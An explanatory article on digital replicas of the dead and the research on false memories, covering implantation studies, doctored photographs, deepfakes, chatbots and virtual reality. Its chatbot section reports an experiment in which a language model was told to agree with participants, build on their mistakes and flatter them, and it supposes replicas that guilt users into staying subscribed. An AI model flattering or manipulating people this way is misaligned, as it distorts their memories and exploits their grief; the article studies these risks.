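# False Memories and Exploited Empathy: Digital Replicas of Loved Ones and the Dead

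## What are digital replicas, memory implantation and exploited empathy?

A digital replica is a computer-generated imitation of the words, voice, face or body of a particular person, living or dead, that other people can watch or interact with. Most customers want a replica of a dead relative, but Walsh (2023) reports that one heartbroken woman had a Chinese company make a replica of her ex-boyfriend. A replica of a dead person that can converse is called a deadbot or griefbot.

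Such systems raise two worries. People may come to remember things that only a machine ever showed or told them. They may also act on love, grief or trust for someone who is not there, in ways that benefit somebody else.

SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a case of the first kind. The blog post is about a Fudan University study of 26 people who had talked to simulations of their dead for at least a month. One of them had built a chatbot of her grandmother on a general-purpose AI platform, using what she remembered of her grandmother's speech, habits and stories. When she showed it a photograph, the chatbot replied that the day had been windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman did not remember any of this. She asked the researchers whether she had forgotten a real event or the chatbot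 had invented one. With her grandmother dead, she had no way to find out, so at the time of the interview she had an unresolved doubt rather than a false memory.

The best-known case of the second kind is less clear-cut. A woman of about 80 in Shandong province, in eastern China, had video calls with a digital replica of her only son, who had died in a car accident. Her family feared the news would harm her weak heart, so they hired a technician, Zhang Zewei, to create the replica. She believed her son had moved away for work, and on the calls she told him that she missed him and asked when he would come home.

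News outlets disagree about what she was talking to. Yan, in *China family creates AI clone to comfort elderly mum*, presents the case as recent and describes an AI creation that could chat. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) dates Zhang's video about the case to July 2023 and says Zhang performed the calls himself, with the dead man's face and voice laid over his own. CGTN's version is more believable because it includes Zhang's remark that he was unprepared for hearing the word "mom", and because Walsh reported in December 2023 that Zhang's company, Super Brain, sold this service. So the mother was probably expressing her love to a replica whose answers Zhang chose himself.

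### Kinds of replica, from text to a full body

The simplest replicas consist of text alone, and they need very little to start from. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, asked 16 bereaved people for a brief description of someone they had lost: the relationship, the personality, the way of talking. An operator gave this to the language model GPT-4 with an instruction to answer as that person, and passed the replies into an ordinary chat window. The researchers had expected to edit the replies extensively. In practice they made only light changes. (A second version talked about the dead person in the third person, like a family archivist. The researchers call this "representation" and the first-person version "reincarnation".)

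Other text replicas start with more source material. People have used a service called Project December to converse with a model trained on a dead person's own messages, and startups now work from emails, photographs and voice recordings, as CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* reported in July 2026. The source matters for memory because a replica built from someone's letters at least contains what that person wrote, while one built from a questionnaire contains what a survivor remembers, with the model supplying the rest.

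A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. Makers build it from recordings, such as old voicemails or voice notes. An animated photograph needs only a still image, which software sets in motion. Both are cheap. City News Service's *In China, AI brings the dead 'back,' raises questions for the living* (2026) reports that Chinese online shops offer to animate a picture for about 20 yuan (roughly three US dollars) and to add a cloned voice for about 100 yuan.

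A video avatar combines these into a moving, speaking face on a screen. Making one takes photographs, video and recordings. Super Brain charges 1,000 to 10,000 yuan and needs about a month. The more expensive packages sometimes include a tablet, so using the avatar is like a video call. In 2023 Zhang quoted Walsh 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for a basic avatar, so the entry price seems to have fallen to about a tenth in under three years, though the two products may not be the same. Some video avatars are only for watching. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) describes a panel with Stacey Wales, whose family made an AI-generated courtroom statement that depicted her dead brother.

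The richest kind of replica is a full body in extended reality (XR). XR includes virtual reality, which replaces what the user sees, and augmented or mixed reality, which adds virtual things to the real scene. In XR, a life-size replica can stand in front of the user. To be convincing, it needs the person's shape and their way of moving. Motion capture can record movement, which the philosophers Madary and Metzinger (2016), in *Real Virtuality*, think is individual enough to act as a "kinematic fingerprint". They belonged to a European project that aimed to let untrained users quickly and easily make an avatar of any human being. Users could then face the avatar or wear it as their own body. Because an avatar outlasts the person it copies, Madary and Metzinger expected people to "resurrect" the dead in virtual reality. They thought this might be very useful in therapy but could easily cause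 profound trauma.

For memory, whether a replica can produce anything new probably matters more than how rich it is. HereAfter AI lets relatives ask a dead person questions and hear answers in that person's own voice. This sounds like a conversation, but the product only selects and replays answers the person recorded while alive. MyWishes sends messages that the dead person scheduled in advance, according to Monash Lens' *An eerie 'digital afterlife' is no longer science fiction*. Morris and Brubaker's *Generative Ghosts* (2024) uses this distinction to define a "generative ghost", which must provide more than access, even interactive access, to material that the person produced in life.

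A generative replica composes new sentences using a language model, which chooses words that fit the conversation so far, including the description of the dead person and whatever the user has just typed. The model doesn't check whether an event took place. If it is given a photograph of a grandmother outdoors, a sentence about wind and a scarf fits very well, whether or not it is true. A recording can also mislead, because it leaves something out or because the speaker was wrong or lying, but it cannot add an outing that nobody described.

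Sometimes the invention is intentional. The parents of a girl who died at nine asked Zhang to recreate her, and they now give the replica an imagined schooling, hobbies and milestones, which it uses to generate a life she never had. City News Service asks whether such a replica recreates the child or projects what the living wish for. As far as memory goes, the parents are in a better position than the woman with the photograph, because they know which parts they made up.

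### How a memory loses its origin

The brain reconstructs an event each time a person remembers it, even though remembering feels like playing back a recording. It keeps pieces of the event, such as a face, a phrase or a mood. During recall, it assembles them into a scene and fills the gaps with general knowledge, later conversations and assumptions about what must have happened. That scene then influences the next recall. This usually works well enough, but a story can drift over years of honest retelling, and a detail added last year can feel as old as the rest.

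People have to judge where a memory came from, because memories don't come with their origin attached. They usually do this quickly and without noticing, based on the quality of what comes to mind. They tend to take a memory for something they lived through if it is full of sights and sounds and has a place and a time, and for something they heard or imagined if it is thin. Psychologists call this judgment source monitoring. When it fails, a person remembers something but credits it to the wrong origin, which is called source confusion.

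A false memory is a recollection of an event that did not happen, or that happened in an importantly different way. This is different from being mistaken about where a memory came from. For example, a man may be certain that he saw his brother fall off a pony when they were small, but he may have put the scene together from a picture of the pony in the family album and the story their mother tells every Christmas. If so, he is wrong about the source of his memory, but it isn't a false memory because he is right about the event.

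Memory implantation is narrower still. It means causing someone to remember a whole personal event that never took place. If a man remembers his brother falling off the pony when it was his cousin who fell, his memory has a wrong detail in it. If there was never a pony, somebody has implanted the event. A method that can alter a detail may not be able to implant an event, so experiments on altered details cannot settle whether replicas could implant events. The scarf would have been a borderline case, because the photograph shows that the day was real and the chatbot's reply added a small incident to it.

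Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, has named a related harm "mnemonic distortion". It happens when deadbots, which Ward calls "interactive personality constructs of the dead", misrepresent a dead person and the misrepresentations become part of how people remember that person. The term applies even if nobody misremembers a particular event. For example, a replica that is always patient could lead a family to remember their grandmother as more patient than she was.

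### Feeling that a scene is real while knowing that it is not

Virtual reality gets special attention in this debate because of two illusions that Mel Slater, a researcher at the University of Barcelona, distinguished in 2009. Place illusion is the feeling of being in the place that the headset shows. Plausibility is the feeling that the events there are really happening. Slater and colleagues restate both in *A Separate Reality* and call them orthogonal, meaning they can vary independently. A user might feel present in a virtual kitchen but find the woman at the stove unconvincing because she never looks up when spoken to.

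In Slater's account, a user experiencing either illusion knows for sure that the scene is virtual but responds as if it were real. In the standard demonstration, which Madary and Metzinger describe, participants in headsets stand at the edge of a deep virtual pit and lean over to drop a beanbag onto a target at the bottom. In the laboratory, they are standing on a wooden ledge an inch and a half high. They believe they are in no danger, yet their heart rate and skin conductance, two signs of stress, go up. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, participants reacted as if the electric shocks they gave were real, although they believed the shocks were virtual.

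Other people add to the effect. In *Beyond Speculation About the Ethics of Virtual Reality* (2021), Slater lists "co-presence", the sense of sharing a space with someone who is physically elsewhere, among the illusions that virtual reality can produce. Madary and Metzinger add that a virtual world feels more real the more its inhabitants recognize and respond to the user, and they expect this to hold even when the social contact is an illusion. They use "social hallucination" to mean a vivid sense of dealing with a person when only software is there. A replica that greets a woman by her childhood nickname seems well suited to producing one.

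A replica can feel real to people who know it isn't, even without a headset. Participants in Manning and colleagues' study had met the operator who handled the replies, and they waited 60 to 90 seconds for each one. They still described the first-person replica as vivid and emotionally charged, and said it gave them a sense of renewed presence that could be comforting or unsettling.

Users who know they are looking at a virtual scene could still end up with false memories of it, because source monitoring happens afterward, perhaps years later, and relies on whatever evidence remains in the memory. A virtual scene could leave the kind of evidence that usually marks a lived event, such as a place, a viewpoint and the feel of one's own body turning to look. Whether people actually confuse the two is a question for experiments on virtual scenes. With one technique, substitutional reality, users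 may be mistaken during the experience itself. It replaces the user's view with a panoramic video of a real place, live or recorded, and Madary and Metzinger warn that users may lose the insight that it is an illusion.

### Being moved and being exploited

Exploiting empathy means using a person's feeling for someone, or for an imitation of someone, to get something from them that benefits the exploiter and not them. Strong feeling alone is not evidence of exploitation. A widow who weeps at her husband's cloned voice may have wanted to be moved. Many grief researchers accept the theory of continuing bonds, which holds that keeping a relationship with the dead can be a normal part of grief, so her wish to hear him is not a sign that anything is wrong.

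Deception alone is not exploitation either, though it often helps an exploiter. The family in Shandong thoroughly deceived the old woman, but according to CGTN they did it for her peace of mind, and there is no report that they gained anything from her. They may still have wronged her, but they did not exploit her in this sense. Zhang's case is less clear because he posted the story online. He says he had the family's permission, but one viewer accused him of exploiting goodwill to promote himself.

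Companies can also exploit users without deceiving them. A subscriber might know that her mother's replica is a program, yet pay for another year because it asks her, in her mother's voice, not to go when she tries to cancel. Monash Lens similarly suggests that companies could use replicas of the dead to advertise products, but gives no example of this happening. If people can react emotionally to things they know aren't real, as they do at the virtual pit, telling users that they are talking to a machine may do little to protect them from this kind of pressure.

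### Where the worry began

Philosophers were writing about replicas in virtual reality before most people could buy a headset. Madary and Metzinger published their paper in February 2016, with the first big consumer headsets due that year. Their university, Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, called it the first code of conduct for the technology (*First code of conduct for the use of virtual reality established*, 2016).

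Madary and Metzinger start from the claim that surroundings shape behavior without people noticing. In virtual reality, whoever builds the world controls all of the surroundings and can change them at will. The effects can also outlast the session. In one experiment, people who had inhabited an aged avatar of themselves tended afterwards to put more money toward retirement. Madary and Metzinger conclude that virtual worlds offer new and powerful means of manipulation, especially when commercial, political, religious or governmental interests run them. Experiments give the premises some support, but the conclusion goes well beyond that evidence, since the studies put people in headsets for minutes and Madary and Metzinger themselves call for long-term research. They also warn that a stolen avatar could be used for impersonation and fraud, and they want regulators to consider who owns an avatar.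 None of their code's recommendations concerns false memory.

That worry appears in a 2020 paper by Slater and colleagues, *The Ethics of Realism in Virtual and Augmented Reality*. Their worst cases included people who later remember virtual events as real, and hacked copies of people the user knows. They offered these scenarios as speculation, not evidence. A year later, Slater more bluntly called the ethical literature on the subject "wholly speculative", naming the 2016 code and his own 2020 paper.

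Slater wanted experiments but saw why they are awkward to run. To test whether a replica can change minds, researchers could have participants meet a virtual copy of a famous politician who argues convincingly for a conspiracy theory. If it works, the researchers will have persuaded people of a falsehood. Slater suggested a second session in which the same politician makes fun of everything said in the first, but it is unknown whether that would undo the damage. Another of his proposals, which avoids this problem, is to put people in a drab, empty virtual world and see whether they come out delighted by ordinary life. This would test whether time in virtual reality changes how people see the real world.

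None of the experiments that Slater sketched in 2021 tests memory. Psychologists already had decades of results on that subject, most of them from methods no more immersive than a family story or a doctored photograph.

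## Can words, edited pictures and chatbots create false memories?

In 1995 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell told 24 adults that they had got lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five. The participants' relatives had said this never happened. By the end of the experiment, six of the 24 remembered all or part of the false event.

Psychologists have since repeated this with other events and larger groups, and most memory researchers accept that words alone can implant a memory in some people. They disagree sharply about how many, partly because they disagree about what counts as a memory. The experiments with AI-edited pictures and chatbots are newer. Most test whether people misremember a picture or video they saw a few minutes earlier, which is an easier question.

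### How to implant an event

In *Lost in the Mall Again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the 1995 experiment with 123 people in Ireland and published their materials. First, a relative of each participant, usually a parent, described several real events from the participant's childhood, leaving out stories the family often told. The relative also said where the family used to shop, who usually went along and which shops the child liked, and confirmed that the child had never got lost in a shopping centre. The researchers excluded 63 people whose relatives thought this might have happened.

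The researchers used these facts to write a false story for each participant. One participant read about running ahead into Dunnes Stores in Charleville to choose sweets, losing sight of their mother and crying until an elderly lady helped. Each false story came third in a list of four, and the other three were true. Participants believed their relative had supplied all four. They wrote down what they remembered of each event, or that they did not remember it.

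Participants then had two interviews by video call, a week or two apart. The interviewers were friendly but kept pushing for more, with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you." Sometimes a memory did seem to come back. One participant, who had remembered nothing the week before, described running down some stairs into a shop called Penney's and waiting with an old woman in a navy skirt. The standard story mentions an elderly lady but doesn't describe her clothes.

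The researchers found a full or partial memory of the false event in 15% of the written answers, 19% of the first interviews and 35% of the second. That 35% was 43 people, 10 with a full memory and 33 with a partial one. Loftus and Pickrell's figure was 25%, or six people out of 24. A result from so small a sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 45%, so the two results do not conflict.

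Reports of the true events also rose, from 75% to 87%. Some of these extra memories were probably real ones that participants recalled with effort. Others may have formed in the same way as the false ones, since participants had read stories about the true events too.

Some researchers also ask participants to picture the event. This probably makes source monitoring harder, because an imagined scene acquires sights and sounds of its own. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes several early variants of the method run by the psychologist Ira Hyman. Hyman and colleagues told 20 students about a false childhood event, either a birthday party with a clown or a night in hospital with an ear infection. Nobody remembered it in the first interview, but 20% described it in the second. Another 51 students heard about more unusual incidents, such as spilling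 a punch bowl over the bride's parents at a wedding. Nobody remembered these at first either, but about 25% did by the third interview.

Hyman and Pentland then used the wedding story to test the effect of imagination directly. Of the students who went through guided imagery, 36% came to remember at least some of the event, compared with 12% of those who simply thought about it. These figures come from *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review by Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews, the method's most persistent critics.

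The average across studies is close to the Irish result. Scoboria and colleagues applied one coding standard to eight implantation studies and found false memories in about 30% of participants. Another 23% accepted the false event to some degree without remembering it.

### Why a relative's word matters

Everyone has forgotten most of the year they were five, so not remembering an event from that age is weak evidence that it never happened. If a mother tells her child a false story about that year, the child has good reason to believe her and to keep searching for the memory. Drouin and colleagues describe one theory in which people adopt a false memory when they accept that the event is plausible, construct a picture or story of it, and then mistake their construction for experience. A relative's word makes the event plausible and gives the person a reason to start imagining it.

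*Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) adds that participants have no reason to be suspicious. Nobody in the family would gain from lying about a shopping trip, and the true stories earlier in the list make the false one easier to trust. The false story also comes with a complete plot, so participants only need to fill in the details. Szojka and colleagues conclude that implanting a false memory takes a specific set of highly suggestive techniques, and they object to using these experiments to cast doubt on allegations of child sexual abuse.

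A newer method, blind implantation, doesn't involve a relative. In *Trained but still tricked*, Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) had 294 people mark which events on a list had happened to them in childhood. The researchers later told each participant that he or she had confirmed five events, one of which the participant had in fact denied. Of the participants, 15% believed the denied event had happened but didn't remember it, and only 3.4% reported a memory of it. In Murphy and colleagues' study, 52% of participants said they believed the false event had happened and 14% said they remembered it.

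The gap is consistent with a relative's word mattering, but it doesn't show how much, because Bücken and colleagues also used different events, asked their questions differently, and had no interviewer pushing for more. Their participants had also said a week earlier that the event never happened. Other blind implantation studies have found false beliefs and memories in about 30% of participants.

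The event itself makes a large difference too. In *The effect of plausibility and suggested event frequency* (2026), another blind implantation study, the combined rate of false beliefs and memories ranged from 9.1% for an implausible event that supposedly happened repeatedly to 52% for a plausible one that supposedly happened once. In an older study covered by Brewin and Andrews' review, researchers tried to convince 20 teenagers and young adults that they had got lost in a mall and had received an enema. Three remembered getting lost and none remembered the enema, which suggests that there are limits to what a trusted source can make people remember.

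A deadbot that imitates someone's mother would play the roles of both the relative and the interviewer in the experiments. The relative vouched for a story through a researcher, and the interviewer had two or three sessions to draw out a memory. The deadbot could present the story as true in the mother's manner and return to it every evening. Users who know it is a program have less reason to believe it than participants had to believe their real mothers, but they may still believe it if they think the story comes from the imitated mother's letters or messages.

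Correcting the mistake could also be harder, because nobody could tell the woman whose chatbot told her about the scarf that the story was false and how it had been made up. Participants in the Irish study were told both by their interviewers at the end. The follow-up study, *Unringing the bell*, calls this debriefing successful, and Drouin and colleagues report that it worked for the vast majority.

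General education about memory is a doubtful substitute. In 2021, Oeberst and colleagues warned participants that memories can come from other people's stories and that false memories exist, and the rate of false reports fell back to its starting level. Bücken and colleagues tried a more active training, but it didn't reduce false memories. After the training, 5.1% of the trained group reported a false memory, compared with 2.9% of the untrained group, and about a fifth of each group held a false belief. Bücken and colleagues suspect that false memories are especially hard to correct when people think the suggestion was their own.

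### How many people really remember?

A participant in an implantation study can believe the mall story without remembering it, just as most people believe their parents about where they were born. Murphy and colleagues therefore asked everyone at the end of the second interview whether they remembered the event. Only 17 people (14%) said they remembered the false event. Another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened.

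The participants whom Murphy and colleagues classed as having a false memory were not very sure of it. Asked how willing they would be to testify in court that each event had happened, on a scale from 1 to 10, they averaged 3.5 for the false event and 6.7 for the true ones. When the interviewers revealed that one of the four stories was false, 85% of all participants correctly identified it. Outsiders were easier to convince. In a separate test, 1,006 people who had not been warned that some events were false read extracts from the interviews, and they judged the speaker to be remembering the false event 39% of the time.

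Critics Andrews and Brewin analysed the transcripts that Murphy and colleagues had made available to other researchers. In *Lost in the Mall?*, they divided the story into six core details: being about five, being lost for a long time, crying, the particular shopping centre, the older woman and the reunion with the family. On average, the 43 people recalled fewer than two of these details. Among those with a supposedly full memory, 20% did not explicitly recall being lost; among those with a partial memory, 58% did not.

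Andrews and Brewin also found that about half of the 43 described a similar event that may really have happened to them, such as getting lost in another shop. One participant said that "me getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence". After excluding these people, requiring a minimum of core details and considering participants' own judgment, Andrews and Brewin counted five false memories instead of 43, or 4% of the sample. In Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, they conclude that completely false memories are not easy to implant.

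Wade, Loftus and colleagues defended the method in 2025 in *Still Lost in the Mall*. They argue that memory is reconstructive, so a false memory should contain pieces of real ones. Someone who combines a real shop and a real fright with a stranger who never existed therefore has a false memory. They add that a low rate can still matter in practice. Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, object to how details are counted. According to Drouin and colleagues' summary of their reply, the count gives the name of the shopping centre as much weight as being lost. It also includes the child's age, which none of the people with full memories mentioned, presumably because people seldom mention their age when telling a childhood story.

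The reply about reconstruction is correct, but it does not fully answer the critics. If someone really got lost in one shop and now places the episode in another, the experiment has altered a real memory, whereas Loftus and Pickrell claimed to have implanted a new one. However, Andrews and Brewin say that the participants who mentioned real experiences clearly distinguished them from the suggested one. If so, these participants could also have formed a false memory, and excluding all of them seems too strict.

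Neither count is very reliable. Szojka and colleagues point out that the coders on each team often disagreed with one another. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Psychologists generally want at least 0.7 or 0.8. Murphy and colleagues' coders reached 0.60, and Andrews and Brewin's were as low as 0.49 on some details.

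Researchers had a similar exchange earlier, in 2016, when Brewin and Andrews estimated that at most 15% of people are susceptible to false childhood memories. Nash, Wade and colleagues replied in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* (2016) that the real figure was higher, that false memories become more common with each interview, and that even 15% would be a serious problem. But when Shaw and Porter reported that 70% of their participants came to remember committing a crime as teenagers, Wade and colleagues recoded the data and lowered the rate of false memories to between 26% and 30%. They thought that many of the others Shaw and Porter had counted had only accepted the story or speculated about it.

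The best single figure from the Irish study is probably the 14% who said they remembered getting lost, because it relies on their own reports rather than a coding scheme. It includes up to three people who may really have got lost, since they still claimed to remember it after the debriefing. It also leaves out the larger group who believed the story without remembering it. Belief alone may be enough to harm a bereaved family, because a grandson who believes an invented story about his grandmother can pass it on to his children even if he doesn't remember it happening.

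### Doctored photographs and deepfakes

False memories of a hot-air balloon ride are harder to explain away as real events that the parents forgot. Plenty of children get lost in shops without their parents remembering it, but a parent is unlikely to forget a balloon ride. In 2002 Wade and colleagues edited real childhood photographs of 20 students to show each of them on a balloon ride. They showed each student the edited picture alongside three real photographs in three interviews over about two and a half weeks. In the first interview, 35% of the students remembered something of the ride. By the third, 50% did, four clearly and six partially. The students described surroundings and feelings that were not in the picture. Drouin and colleagues report that a recent Norwegian version with a Viking ship found a false memory rate of 40%.

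These studies make it difficult to argue that participants were only recalling real events. But they are tiny, and a result of ten people out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 30% and 70%. Neither study shows that the photograph caused the false memories, because every student saw one. Garry and Wade later compared doctored photographs with written stories and found the photographs no better at producing false memories. They suggested that people process a story more deeply.

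The evidence on deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced a person's face or voice, supports the same conclusion. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, searched for experiments published up to April 2024 and found only two on memory. In one, Murphy and Flynn presented events that never happened as text, text with a photograph or a deepfake. In the other, Murphy and colleagues showed people film clips with the wrong famous actors and asked whether they remembered the film. The deepfakes produced false memories, but no more than a written description did. Ching and colleagues call this finding tentative and suggest that worries about a unique effect of deepfakes on memory may be overblown.

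Both deepfake experiments tested people immediately, so neither could have detected any later change in a video's effect. Ching and colleagues mention one possible change, the "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message after forgetting their reasons for doubting it.

### AI edits to pictures people have just seen

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, including Loftus, used AI to edit pictures in *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024). They showed 200 Americans 24 pictures for about five seconds each, including a wedding, travel views and politicians shaking hands. After two minutes of Pac-Man, the participants saw a second set labelled "AI-enhanced image". One group of 50 saw the original pictures again. Another saw a set in which AI had changed 12 of the 24, for example by adding a military vehicle or altering a woman's expression. The other two groups saw five-second AI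 videos, made either from the originals or from the edited set.

Everyone then answered questions about the original pictures, such as whether the bride had been smiling. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. People who saw videos of edited pictures gave 2.05 times as many wrong answers as people who saw the originals again, and their confidence in those answers was 1.19 times as high.

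The doubling amounts to a little over two extra errors per person. On the 12 pictures that mattered, the group with edited videos was wrong 38.7% of the time, or about 4.6 times per person. The group that saw only the originals was wrong 18.9% of the time, or about 2.3 times per person, because they had forgotten or guessed badly, not because anyone had misled them.

38.7% − 18.9% = 19.8 percentage points

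4.6 − 2.3 = 2.3 pictures per person

So the edited videos added wrong answers on about two pictures in 12, or about half of that group's errors. The other half would probably have happened without the edits.

Even this difference may slightly overstate the effect of the edited pictures. The comparison group saw the correct pictures twice, which should have improved their memory of them, so part of the gap could come from that second look. A group that saw nothing the second time would have helped to separate the two effects.

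Edited still pictures produced an error rate of 31.4%, 12.5 percentage points higher than the originals. Animating them added another 7.3 points, but the researchers don't include this increase among the significant differences they report for false memories. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect of editing than for the extra effect of video. No group simply read a false description, so the experiment can't show that AI pictures mislead people more than a sentence would.

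Participants knew from the label that the second set had gone through some kind of AI filter, though not what it had changed, and many still mixed up the two versions. The experiment plausibly models what happens when someone lets an app improve their holiday photographs and later wrongly remembers a sunny day. It is less like forming a false belief from a picture that one once flew in a balloon. The researchers used copyright-free pictures of strangers and places, so the test did not involve participants' own pasts, and it came within minutes.

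### Chatbots that lead and agree

Memory researchers have known since the 1970s that a leading question can change what a witness remembers. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether such questions have a stronger effect when they come from a chatbot than from a form. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One question asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

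One group answered the questions in a written survey, and another answered a chatbot with a fixed script. For a third group, a language model commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed the model to agree with participants and reinforce whatever they said. If a participant said yes to the question about the camera, the model confirmed the answer, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail. A comparison group had no interview. All four groups then took a memory test and repeated it a week later.

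| After the video | False memories on the five misleading points | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of the five misleading points, not of people, although Chan and colleagues sometimes write as if 36.4% of users had been misled. Compared with no interview, the agreeable chatbot raised the share by 25.6 percentage points on the first day and 16.4 a week later. The gap narrowed because people who had no interview made more mistakes after a week. Those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than people who had no interview.

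The comparison between the two chatbots is the most useful one for understanding replicas. Both asked the same questions, but one also flattered the participant and built on each mistake, which added almost 10 points on the first day. The researchers had to instruct the model to do this. A company might not need to, since a replica that contradicts its user about their shared past would probably be unpopular.

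A chatbot can also mislead without asking questions. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment, published at a 2025 conference on user interfaces, in which a conversational AI slipped slight misinformation into its conversations with users. The users formed more false memories as a result, and also remembered less of the correct information. A bereaved person might mind losing true memories more than gaining false ones.

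In these chatbot experiments, as with the edited pictures, people were remembering material that the researchers had given them. Getting someone to misremember a stranger's robbery is probably easier than getting them to remember a childhood event that never happened. But a chatbot could in principle follow the whole implantation procedure. Chan and colleagues note that, in Scoboria's pooled data, the rate of false memories rose from about 30% to 46.1% when the suggestion included details from the person's own life, the researchers asked them to imagine the event, and there was no photograph. A deadbot has such details from its users and can ask them to picture a scene without showing a photograph. In the implantation studies, people had to collect the family details and conduct the interviews. Software could do this for millions of users, so even a success rate of 4% would affect many of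 them.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

One recent AI experiment tested people's memory of something they had done themselves. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and asked for five short ideas on each. Participants then wrote a sentence about every idea. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, the researchers showed them their sentences, mixed with others they had never seen, and asked where each idea and its wording had come from.

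People were best at identifying where an idea came from when they had done everything themselves, and worst when they had shared the work with a chatbot. When they had the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, their odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 86% lower than for unaided work. When the chatbot supplied the idea and they wrote the sentence, the odds were 95% lower. They also overestimated how well they had done.

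An 86% drop in the odds of being right means a smaller percentage drop in accuracy. Suppose that people are right about the source of 90% of their unaided ideas, so the odds are 9 to 1. Odds that are 86% lower would be 1.26 to 1, or about 56% accuracy. Guessing between the two possible sources would give 50%.

Participants in this experiment made source-monitoring errors about their own recent work. The ideas were about public problems, so nobody acquired a false memory of their childhood. But a text replica built from a survivor's own memories also combines material from the person and the machine. If people lose track within a week of who thought of an idea about plastic waste, a daughter may not know after a year of conversations with a replica of her father which of his stories she supplied and which the replica generated.

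## Can a virtual reality experience be remembered as a real one?

Someone who spends ten minutes on a virtual beach comes away with a genuine memory. They did look out at the waves and turn their head to follow a gull, although they did so in a headset. Unlike participants in the shopping mall and balloon ride experiments, they don't need an interviewer to talk them into remembering it. The memory becomes false only if they later forget that the beach was virtual.

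In experiments, adults forget whether they saw some objects in virtual reality (VR) or in real life, sometimes within minutes. There is much less evidence that people come to remember a whole virtual event as something that really happened to them. Researchers usually cite a 2009 experiment with 55 children as evidence for this.

### Children who watched themselves swim with whales

Kathryn Segovia and Jeremy Bailenson tried to give preschool and elementary school children false memories of doing unusual things. *VR Side-Effects* (Cheymol and Lopes, 2025) gives the example of swimming with whales. Segovia and Bailenson randomly assigned each child to one of four groups. One group watched a virtual version of themselves performing the action, another watched a different virtual child do it, a third imagined the event without VR, and an idle group did none of these. The researchers questioned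 every child before this step, immediately after it and about five days later.

Preschool children were equally likely to form false memories in all four groups, including the idle group, which saw nothing virtual. Repeated questions from an adult may have been enough. Researchers still often cite the experiment as evidence that VR can give preschoolers false memories. Cheymol and Lopes do, and so does *Memory Manipulations in Extended Reality* (Bonnail, Tseng and colleagues, 2023).

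Among the elementary school children, the more informative group, both those who had watched themselves in VR and those who had only imagined the event formed significantly more false memories than the idle group. Watching another child had no significant effect.

The result for imagination means that the headset was not necessary to produce false memories, which fits the earlier results on guided imagery in adults. A likely explanation is that VR and imagination both gave the children a picture of themselves doing something, and they later took the picture as a sign that they had done it. A picture of another child swimming with whales would be weaker evidence that they had swum with whales themselves.

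The experiment gives no reason to think that VR is better than imagination at creating false memories, but it cannot show that the two are equally effective either. Dividing 55 children among four conditions and two age groups leaves about seven in each combination, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

Even the comparison with the idle group provides weak evidence. After a correction for the uneven spread of scores, the p-value for children who had watched themselves was .03 in the interview right after the session and .06 five days later. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and psychologists usually want it below .05. The weaker result came from the later interview, which is the better test of a lasting memory.

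VR may still differ from imagination in who controls the content. A child who imagines swimming with whales has to make up the water, the whales and the feeling of being there, and may do so half-heartedly. In VR, every child sees the same finished scene, and its creator decides what is in it.

### Toy animals on a table, in a headset and on a screen

In *The human source memory system struggles to distinguish virtual reality and reality*, Rubo, Messerli and Munsch tested adults in 2021 with an easier task. They made 3D computer models of 30 realistic toy animals. Participants sat at a table and saw each animal for five seconds, either as the physical toy on the table, as the model on a virtual table in a headset, or as the model on a computer monitor. The virtual table and room imitated the real ones.

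Each round used two of these three sources, with 15 animals from each. Participants then looked at pictures of all 30 animals, said where they had seen each one in that round, and rated how confident they were. They knew beforehand that they would be asked where they had seen the animals. Everyone did six rounds, and the experiment took less than an hour.

Participants confused VR with reality in 16.6% of their answers, the monitor with reality in 10.8%, and VR with the monitor in 25.6%. Their memories of VR therefore resembled memories of reality more than their memories of the monitor did, but they resembled memories of the monitor even more.

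The extra confusion with VR is small in absolute terms. Participants misremembered 17.5% of the animals they had seen in VR as having been on the real table, compared with 11.1% of those they had seen on the monitor.

17.5% × 15 = 2.6 animals per round

11.1% × 15 = 1.7 animals per round

So VR led to about one more mistake of this kind than the monitor in a round of 15 animals. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because the pandemic stopped recruitment at 19 participants.

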